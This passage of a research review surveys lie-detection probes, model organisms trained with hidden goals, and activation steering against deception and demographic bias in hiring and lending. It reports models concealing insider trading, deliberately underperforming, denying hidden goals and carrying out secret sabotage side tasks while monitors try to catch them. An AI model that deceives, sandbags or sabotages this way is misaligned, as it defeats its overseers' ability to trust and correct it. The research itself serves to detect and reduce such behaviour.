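Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a supervised probe on a similar contrast. They tested it on cases where Llama 3.3 70B deceived someone, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test, and its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They considered such probes promising, but not good enough for a robust defence against deception.

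They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set this threshold, and the catch rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. The AUROCs don't depend on a threshold, so this correction doesn't affect them.

Small choices in the training prompts can matter more than the kind of probe. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Prompts written for particular types of deception raised the average AUROC across ten datasets by 0.108, a relative gain of 20.5%, which implies a starting point of only about 0.53. On new data, a probe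 can even rank lies and honest answers in the wrong order. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, all five linear probes gave significantly lower scores to lies than to honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

### When is a false answer a lie?

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried to collect lies that models told of their own accord. As in MASK, they looked for contradictions between a model's neutral answers and its answers under pressure. In one case, the model had to choose a chess move after being told it would be deleted if it played too well. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings from eight model families.

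The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but only to between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The trained models seem to have learned what each setting looked like. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

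The labels may be as much to blame as the detectors. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. They give three reasons why a contradiction might not be a lie:

- The model may not know why it answered as it did. If a star beside an option influences its choice and it then justifies the choice on other grounds, it may be making up a plausible reason without concealing anything.
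- The false answer may be a reflex. A stick insect causes false beliefs in birds without planning to.
- The context may change what the model believes, so that a model playing a press officer sincerely holds the press officer's view while it plays the part.

The first possibility complicates the use of probes, because an activation can contain information that the model cannot report. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether activations reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer. A linear probe found this information in two models, but systems trained to describe activations in words conveyed little of it from the same activations. A probe can therefore show that the hint's influence is decodable without showing that the model believes it was influenced. If the model leaves the hint out of its explanation, the omission is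 dishonest only if the model has that belief.

### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to solve the labelling problem before testing any detectors. They worked with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden trait. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The training may instead have made it believe the sky is green, or taught it to repeat the words as a reflex.

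*Did you lie?* surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Many of these organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The accompanying summary, which has the same title, reports that the ordinary version of this model falsely confessed to hidden goals and similar traits on 17% to 27% of questions. Its confessions are therefore a poor source of labels for lies.

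They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind of organism believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender, another invents academic citations about AI safety, and another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English.

To create each organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and trained the model on the edited responses without the prompt. They kept only lies where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. The training data included these chains of thought, so the model might only have learned to recite the belief. They therefore also tested the organisms on tasks where the belief mattered indirectly. For example, they asked for a French translation of "I was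 very pleased with the trip", where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms applied the trained belief in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

For comparison, the researchers also collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions under 128 system prompts, half of which encouraged honesty and half lying. They included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors:

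- The first is the probe design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which averages its score over the words of the answer.
- The second, the "did you lie" probe, asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activation where it answers yes or no.
- The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and classifies the resulting probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought without the system prompt and rates its confidence that the model lied.

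On instructed lies, all four worked better on more capable models. Across 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. On the organisms, the detectors that used activations or probabilities did much worse. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, organisms |
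|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goldowsky-Dill design** | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| **"Did you lie" probe** | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| **Unrelated questions** | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5. The first probe scored only 0.52, as would a detector that caught 5% of lies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers. But its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. The researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and that threshold evidently didn't suit these conversations.

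The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender organisms' system prompt without extra training, the Goldowsky-Dill design and the unrelated questions still did badly. They therefore seem to have failed because of the kind of lie, since denying a secret differs from misstating a fact. The "did you lie" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the organisms probably came from the training.

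The judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors. But the researchers had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief, and the judge read that chain of thought. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge a circular problem. To show that a model is lying, they have to establish what it really believes, which is already a form of lie detection. They distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful source of evidence among several, from a strong hope, that detectors will justify high confidence about a model's beliefs, such as at least 95% confidence that it does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope.

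### More data and a larger probe

In October 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported much better results with probes, including on seven of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), they try to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer once the pressure is removed, or its training required it to learn the fact.

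They trained their probes almost entirely on the first kind, which is easy to label because anyone can check the falsehood against the conversation. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a truthful or untruthful reply. Their most flexible probe, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and every token of the final exchange.

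The main test involved agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some had only the user's task, while others also had instructions to complete a secret side task, such as sending money to an unauthorised account. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On one set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On another, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

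The gap was wider at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, one probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

However, the probe had an advantage. The monitors could not see the system prompt that assigned the side task, but the agent could, and the probe read the agent's activations. Detecting the assignment alone would not have been enough, because the researchers also counted a saboteur's steps before the sabotage as innocent. For Qwen3.5-397B on SHADE-Arena, there were 11,021 steps by honest agents and 5,875 early steps by saboteurs. A probe that detected only the assignment would rank the later steps above all the honest agents' steps and tie with the early ones, which gives an AUROC of

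(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875)/16,896 ≈ 0.83

The best probes did much better than that, so they must have detected something about what the agent had done.

Someone who read the whole conversation could still establish that this kind of sabotage is false. To test falsehoods that depend on the model's own beliefs, Hollinsworth and colleagues found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then asked each question again with a note saying that the answer key gave a different option. If the model switched without mentioning the key, they asked it whether it would have given the same answer without the note. "Yes" is false even if the note changed what the model believed, so this test avoids the main objection to Ying and colleagues' labels for sycophantic lies. With a threshold set on separate data, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of these falsehoods in all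 but the two smallest models, and flagged at most 7% of honest answers.

The probes did even better on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But a judge labelled these answers by rating how truthful they were, and the researchers dropped the 81% to 92% that fell between clearly truthful and clearly deceptive. The labels also can't distinguish a lie from a false belief the model acquired in training. The same model sometimes answers the same question truthfully, which is the best evidence that its false answers are lies.

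FIBS acknowledges that it consists largely of artificial conversations. In November 2026, FAR.AI published *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent tasks in several domains, to train new probes and test the FIBS probes.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies compared. FAR.AI's probes beat monitors that read only actions, while the best judge in the AI Security Institute's study also read the chain of thought, so both results could hold for the same model. The studies also emphasise different measures, with Cooney and colleagues' most striking figures being balanced accuracies, which depend on a threshold carried over from ordinary chat, while Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly report AUROCs.

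A real difference remains on the organisms that both teams tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared AUROCs for their axial probe, the "did you lie" probe and simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each of which read one layer. The ranges for the linear probes cover four layers:

| Organisms | "Did you lie" probe | Linear probes on FIBS | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four assorted behaviours** | about 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
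| **Hidden belief about gender** | about 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| **Deliberately bad at mathematics** | about 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| **Median** | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The design of the probe explains at least 0.09 of the 0.19 difference in the medians. At the worst of the four layers, a linear probe trained on FIBS did no better than the "did you lie" probe, so the larger dataset on its own made no difference there. At the best layer, the training data and other differences, such as the questions and the choice of honest answers, account for up to 0.11. Hollinsworth and colleagues picked the best layer using the test results, so 0.11 is probably too high.

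The variety of the training data may matter less than the amount. When Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of examples at 39,000, using all 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by no more than 0.005. Adding examples continued to help up to the full dataset. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining more types of lie did not improve performance on new types. Cooney and colleagues got slightly worse results when they trained the Goldowsky-Dill design on more varied data. None of these experiments isolated the effect of variety on the shared organisms, so variety might still matter there.

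It's also unclear how much the activations reveal beyond the model's own probabilities. In another version of the test, the researchers asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" A score based only on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" had a median AUROC of 0.913 over eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The organisms could deny lying and still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer.

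Of these experiments, the test on the eighth organism, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, comes closest to keeping the words the same while varying the belief. When the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For customers on the free tier, it behaves normally and gives similar denials. The probe separated the business-tier lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997. At a threshold that caught 94% of the lies, it flagged only 2% of the free-tier denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may believe it has no hidden goal when in its free-tier persona.

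The mathematics organism is harder to interpret. When the researchers asked whether the model had responded truthfully, the axial probe separated its denials from honest answers with an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that the probe may be working properly, and that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation doesn't mention one. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included a deliberately bad answer from the model. But that answer is also evidence of the behaviour, so the probe no longer has to rely on what the model believes about itself.

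This explanation also conflicts with the other evidence of what the organism believes. In its chain of thought, the organism writes that it is trained to underperform, and in the AI Security Institute's tests it applied its hidden behaviour to new questions more consistently than any other organism. Either the probe failed to detect a lie, or the model learned to recite this reasoning. In the second case, the method that both studies used to verify their labels is unreliable, at least for this organism.

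### Making a model more honest

If a direction represents honesty, steering along it should make a model lie less. In 2026, researchers tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, using a direction fitted to the model's own responses to 50 scenarios under honest and malicious system prompts. They changed only tokens whose readings fell on the dishonest side of a boundary, moving those readings to a fixed target, rather than adding the direction at every token. For example, if the boundary is 1 and the target is 3, readings of −2 and 0.9 both move to 3, but a reading of 1.1 stays the same.

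This raised the model's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%, which is about 60% fewer lies. The same direction also worked in different settings. In the game Among Us, where impostors have to deceive the other players, steering the impostors cut their win rate from 51% to 5%. Steering also raised the MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4% for a model that had become broadly dishonest after training on risky financial advice, although the researchers had taken the direction from the model before that training.

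Earlier comparisons were much less favourable to steering. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* that simple prompting outperformed steering, and Wang and colleagues found that it reduced dishonesty by only about 15%, less than fine-tuning did. The 2026 team attributes its larger effect to better training examples and a search for the best layer. That is plausible, given how much the choice of prompts affects probes. But the experiments used different models and tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

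The steering that improved the MASK score also made answers to ordinary requests worse. A judge preferred the steered model's answers to the original model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Many ordinary tokens have readings near or below the boundary, so the method moves them a long way unnecessarily. A gentler version, which moves tokens near the boundary only slightly, had a win rate of about 42% and still raised the MASK score to 75.5%. MASK counts evasive answers as honest, so some of the gain in either version could come from answers that no longer assert anything rather than from the model saying what it believes.

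## Can a model give fair answers and still hold biased representations?

A model trained not to express stereotypes can still rely on them. Zou and colleagues suspected this of LLaMA-2-Chat, which tended to give cautious non-answers to questions that touched on stereotypes. When they added "Answer as succinctly as possible" to a prompt, the model matched doctors with men and nurses with women. They examined the model's activations to find out whether safety training had removed the bias or only hidden it.

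They fitted a direction to StereoSet's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements about race, then subtracted it from the activations at intermediate layers. The examples concerned only race, but the subtraction also stopped the model from making some stereotyped assumptions about gender and jobs, such as wrongly linking "she" with the nurse in a sentence. The researchers also had models describe patients with sarcoidosis, a disease that causes inflammation in the lungs and other organs:

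| Model | Descriptions mentioning a woman | Descriptions mentioning a black woman |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 96% | 93% |
| **LLaMA-2-Chat-13B** | 97% | 60% |
| **LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, steered** | 55% | 13% |

### One representation of bias?

Zou and colleagues take the transfer from race to gender as a sign that the direction captures a unified representation of bias. But the direction might track how readily the model brings in demographic details of any kind. A model steered to ignore race and gender would also get the pronoun right and describe a more even mix of patients. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the steered model a question where gender matters, such as which patients can get ovarian cancer. Its answer should get worse if steering removes attention to gender, but not if it removes only bias.

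Later researchers have mostly fitted a separate direction for each bias. *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B. One of its test questions describes a car stopped for speeding with David Li and Timothy Schneider inside, and asks who was driving. The model answered "David Li", but after steering it answered that it couldn't tell. Steering improved accuracy on such questions by an average of 12.8%, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to be fair. Separate directions could work even if the biases also shared one. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some families of bias needed strong steering in early layers and others gentle steering in middle layers. That counts against a single direction for every kind of bias, but most of the biases in that study, such as favouring the first option in a list, have nothing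 to do with social groups.

### How many of the patients should be women?

As Zou and colleagues steered the model more strongly, its descriptions settled at half men and half women. An even split isn't necessarily fair, because sarcoidosis affects some groups more than others. *Epidemiology, Pathogenesis, and Diagnosis of Cardiac Sarcoidosis* cites American data from 2010 to 2013, in which the rates per 100,000 were 141.4 for black people, 49.8 for white people, 21.7 for Hispanic people and 18.9 for Asian people. The rate was highest among black women, at 178.5.

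We can use these rates to estimate what share of American patients are black women. The population at the time was roughly 63% white, 16% Hispanic, 12% black and 5% Asian, and black women made up about 6.3%. Their share of patients is then

6.3 × 178.5/(63 × 49.8 + 16 × 21.7 + 12 × 141.4 + 5 × 18.9) ≈ 0.21

The original model's 60% was nearly three times this estimate, and the steered model's 13% was below it. The original model's error resembles a common mistake about probability. Black women are the group most likely to have sarcoidosis, but most people with the disease aren't black women.

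The right share of women among sarcoidosis patients depends on the country. According to *Exploring gender and ethnic disparities in sarcoidosis*, studies in the United States and Japan found slightly higher rates among women, while studies in Sweden and Denmark found more male patients. The steered model's 55% may therefore be about right for American patients and too high for Swedish ones.

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4 made 90% of 1,000 invented heart failure patients male, whereas about half of real patients are male. An even split is the right target here because it matches the real proportion. Subtracting a bias direction can make a model's descriptions more balanced, but the researcher still has to know what proportion to aim for.

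### Hiring with realistic details

Hiring has a clearer standard, since two candidates with the same CV should get the same decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real CVs from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a black or white, male or female candidate, and included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt.

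With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also included the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. With a description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, average gaps reached 12 points. The gaps always favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men.

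The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted one possible cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at greater length, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. None of its reasoning acknowledged the candidate's race or gender. It accepted one CV under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same CV under the name "Todd Baker". Both times it noted the candidate's military background and the CV's poor formatting, but it treated these as minor concerns for Williams and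 as reasons to reject Baker.

Other audits have found different groups at a disadvantage. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models. The oldest, GPT-3.5, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points, while models from 2024 onwards either showed no racial gap or favoured black candidates by up to 3.01 points. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from CVs in Singapore but left clues such as languages and hobbies. The 18 models they tested could infer candidates' ethnicity and gender from these clues, and favoured CVs with clues typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain their choices may have increased the bias.

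### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps by editing activations. They found directions for race and gender using the model-written scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' study, and tested the edit on the real CVs. Let r₁ and r₀ be the average activations for women and men at some layer, and σ the standard deviation of each entry. The method computes

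u = (r₁ − r₀)/σ, rescaled to length 1

b = (r₁·u + r₀·u)/2

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

The first line divides each entry of the difference by its standard deviation, so noisy entries count less. The second finds the midpoint between the two groups' average readings, and the third moves every activation to that midpoint. The researchers made this edit for both race and gender, at every token and every layer.

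Suppose the average activation is (3.6, 1.9) for women and (2.4, 1.1) for men, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The difference is (1.2, 0.8), so

u = (1.2/2, 0.8/1) = (0.6, 0.8)

which already has length 1. The average readings are 3.68 and 2.32, and the midpoint is 3. If Emily's CV produces the activation (4, 2), its reading is 4, and the edit changes it to

(4, 2) − (4 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 1.2)

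If Daniel's CV produces the activation (2, 1), its reading is 2, and the edit changes the activation to (2.6, 1.8). Daniel's and Emily's activations now both have a reading of 3. Projecting out the direction would have set both readings to zero, moving Emily's activation four times as far as the edit did. In early tests, this simpler method left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

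The midpoint edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when CVs had no names but listed membership of a college alumni group. Before the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can suggest more than race. But their race direction came from a separate dataset that didn't rely on colleges, so the edit's success suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

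The edit probably doesn't erase gender from the activations. In the example, it moves the average for women to about (3.19, 1.36) and the average for men to about (2.81, 1.64). Because these averages still differ, the theorem behind LEACE implies that a new linear probe could predict gender better than a constant guess. An edit can apparently make a model's decisions much fairer while leaving some information about the group in its activations.

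The researchers measured the cost in general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and also recorded how the share of candidates accepted changed under the realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 24B** | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| **Gemma-2 27B** | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
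| **Gemma-3 27B** | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| **Gemma-3 12B** | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If an edit closes a gap between two groups of equal size by raising the disadvantaged group's rate to match the other's, the overall rate rises by half the gap. Even if race and gender each had a gap of 12 points and their effects added up, the rise would be only 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more likely to accept candidates from every group. An employer using the edited model would interview about a quarter more people.

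### When the prompt changes

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success transferring an edit from one prompt to another. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications with names that suggested the applicant's race.

Instead of one direction, they looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry the effect of race on the decision. If R is the projection onto the subspace, h the activation for one applicant and s the activation for another, they replaced h with

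h′ = (h − Rh) + Rs

which keeps everything about the first applicant except the part inside the subspace. They adjusted the subspace until this swap changed the model's decision in the same way as swapping the names. For Gemma, it had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and at the best layer the two kinds of swap gave the same admissions decision 85% of the time.

To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's part of the subspace with the average across races. They measured bias by how much decisions varied across four racial groups when the qualifications were the same. In Gemma, averaging reduced bias by 57% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. Projecting out the whole subspace worked well for admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Projecting out 500 random directions also made the model reject everyone, so the edit may simply have removed too much.

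Averaging activations within the subspace fitted to admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan listed the admissions details in bullet points instead of a sentence, the same intervention cut Gemma's overall acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When they stated the applicant's race, the intervention reduced the bias, but replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well.

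Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over better. Their models were larger, they changed only one direction per attribute, and they edited every layer rather than one. Nguyen and Tan also trained their subspace on decisions made under one prompt, so it may have picked up features of that prompt, whereas Karvonen and Marks built their directions from group averages, without using the model's decisions.

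Nguyen and Tan also found that the group Gemma favoured depended on how the prompt conveyed race. When names implied race, Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of black ones. When the prompt stated race directly, it admitted 19% of white applicants and 57% of black ones. Gemma distinguished the groups in both cases, so a probe that only detected race would not reveal which applicants were at a disadvantage.

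### Equal approvals, different activations

The clearest claim that fair answers can coexist with biased representations comes from *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft from May. Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan, location and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name common among black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Their main model was Gemma-3 12B, which Karvonen and Marks had also tested.

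The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the black name in 10. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated with the method used earlier for paired CVs, runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so a large gap is unlikely under this prompt. But the prompt was a short list of facts, and Karvonen and Marks found that this model looked fair with simple hiring prompts and unfair with realistic ones. Its approval rates may also differ more by race in a realistic mortgage application.

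Tripathy and Buckmann looked for differences inside the model by subtracting the average activation for white names from the average for black names, both at the last token. The length of this difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies racial information through most of its layers and suppresses it at the end.

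Much of this growth may have little to do with race. Each layer adds to the running total, so activations can get larger from layer to layer. The difference was about 1% of the size of an individual activation both at layer 24, where it begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Between these layers, it therefore seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the activations.

### What does a push of 40 times show?

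Tripathy and Buckmann then used steering to test whether the difference could change decisions. They multiplied the average difference at a layer, μ, by values from 5 to 40, then added the result to move activations towards the black average or subtracted it to move them towards the white average. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 of the applications with white names. Adding 40μ at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of these approvals into denials. Moving applications with black names towards the white average had much less effect.

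They infer that the model keeps a bias against black applicants and normally prevents it from affecting the decision. The one-sided effect gives this some support, because if the steering only damaged the activations, we might expect a push in the opposite direction to cause about as many denials.

However, the size of the push greatly weakens this inference. Changing a white name to a black one moves the activation by μ on average, so the original audit already tested α = 1, and the approval rates were practically equal. Since μ is about 1% of the size of an activation, 40μ is about 40% of it. No real change of name would move the activation that far, so the model's response to the push may not reflect how it treats a black applicant.

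Even if the model responded in proportion to the amount added, a real name would have only a small effect. Suppose adding 40μ lowers the model's score for "approve", relative to "deny", by 4. Adding μ would then lower it by 0.1, which would change the decision only for applicants within 0.1 of the threshold. Tripathy and Buckmann compared these scores as well as the decisions, and found no significant difference between the groups.

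The one-sided effect is also hard to interpret as prejudice because steering affected the three models differently, though all had given fair answers. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was most effective on applications with black names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent at the layers where it had an effect, so it didn't reliably change decisions. The pattern may therefore depend on how each model's layers happen to process an unusual activation.

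Tripathy and Buckmann included a placebo test, in which they computed the average difference between two sets of names from the same racial group. These differences were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes names from different racial groups and doesn't just register a change of name. It is weaker evidence that the racial difference has an unusually strong effect on decisions, because the draft doesn't mention scaling the placebo vectors up to the same length. Without that scaling, a given α changes the model's activations less.

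The same problem affects a test in which they took the difference from layer 46, one of the last layers, and added it at layer 24. This changed all 32 approvals at α = 10, and they take this as evidence that the later signal is relevant to decisions and not just noise. But the vector from layer 46 was much longer than layer 24's own, so adding it changed the activations much more at the same α.

A direction can also strongly affect decisions without making them unfair to any group. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering along an "expertise" direction noticeably changed hiring rates in every model tested, but that the rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. The mortgage experiment would be more convincing if it steered the model's representation by about as much as actually changing the name does, and compared the results with those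 from placebo vectors of the same length.

### Fewer differences inside, more outside

In *Fair on the Surface?* (August 2026), Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues reported that when they reduced the difference between a model's activations for female and male users, its film and book recommendations became less alike. If differences in activations caused unfair answers, the recommendations should have become more alike. The researchers gave each model a user's past favourites and added either "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". They then compared the two lists of ten recommendations on a scale where 0 means identical, giving more weight to the top of each list. To measure the internal difference, they subtracted the cosine similarity of the two activations from 1 and averaged the result over four layers, giving more weight to layers where a probe could better detect gender.

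Next, they projected out a gender direction at the five layers where the average activations for men and women differed most:

| Model and task | Internal difference before | After | Difference in recommendations before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, books** | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.381 | 0.588 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, films** | 0.0068 | 0.0009 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| **Qwen3-32B, films** | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |

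In all three cases, the activations became more alike while the recommendations became less alike. Lu and colleagues also list results for other models, but those are estimates based on the measured cases, so they aren't further evidence.

The result shows that a smaller internal difference doesn't guarantee more equal treatment, but it doesn't establish that removing gender information makes a model more sexist. The edit set readings to zero, which had damaged the Gemma-3 models in the hiring study, and the researchers suggest that it may have destabilised the recommendations. If so, even a trivial change to the prompt might produce two very different lists. Researchers could test this by giving the edited model two rewordings of the prompt for a woman and measuring how much the lists differ. Removing a random direction would also help separate the effect of losing gender information from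 general damage.

The measure of internal difference also has a problem, because it depends on which activations are used. In Llama-8B, the difference for gender was 0.04 at the words "a woman" or "a man", 0.007 at the last token, and 0.00005 when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Its correlation with the difference in recommendations was −0.24, 0.06 and 0.18 respectively, so larger internal differences tended to go with more similar recommendations in the first case and less similar ones in the other two.

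Some internal difference is unavoidable, because a model with identical activations after "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man" would have failed to process the sentence. It also isn't clear that different recommendations would be unfair. Some users may mention their gender because they want the model to take it into account, while others would find the resulting suggestions patronising.

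### Knowing about a group and being biased against it

Some tasks need demographic information. Suppose a set of symptoms is 500 times as common in people with sarcoidosis as in people without it. We can multiply the odds of having the disease by 500 to get the odds for someone with these symptoms. Using the American rates above,

black women: 0.00179 × 500 ≈ 0.89, a probability of about 47%

white people: 0.00050 × 500 ≈ 0.25, a probability of about 20%

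A doctor might reasonably test a black woman for sarcoidosis sooner than a patient who differs only in race. A model with no information about race would have to give both patients the same probability of having the disease, and might delay the black woman's diagnosis. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove demographic representations, since these may serve legitimate purposes and removing them could make models less capable.

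A model's representations are better described as biased when group membership changes an internal assessment that it shouldn't affect in the task at hand. Containing information about race or gender isn't enough. Race can properly affect a model's estimate of a patient's risk of sarcoidosis, but a job candidate's name shouldn't affect its estimate of how well they can write software.

Researchers can test for biased representations by checking whether changing a name shifts a model's activations along the direction for a concept such as competence. Let d be the change in activation when the name on a CV changes from Daniel to Emily, and let c be the direction for competence, say (0, 1). If d is (2, 0), then d·c = 0, so the activations distinguish the names but the competence reading stays the same. If d is (2, −0.5), the reading falls by 0.5 even though the qualifications are identical.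 In the second case, the model's assessment is biased, provided that the direction tracks competence. In the mortgage study, researchers could fit a direction for creditworthiness using credit scores, then check whether a name associated with Black applicants lowers the reading.

A biased assessment might not affect the verdict. The screening model imagined earlier penalised women's scores but cancelled out the penalty until the employer changed its instructions. Under this definition, the model would be internally biased even while its decisions were fair.

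Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that something like this can happen in practice. The models they tested gave fair answers to simple prompts but unfair answers to more realistic ones. Moving the activations to a midpoint within their normal range largely removed the gap. This suggests that representations of race and gender contributed to the unfair verdicts, although the researchers didn't test whether these representations did so by changing the model's assessment of competence.

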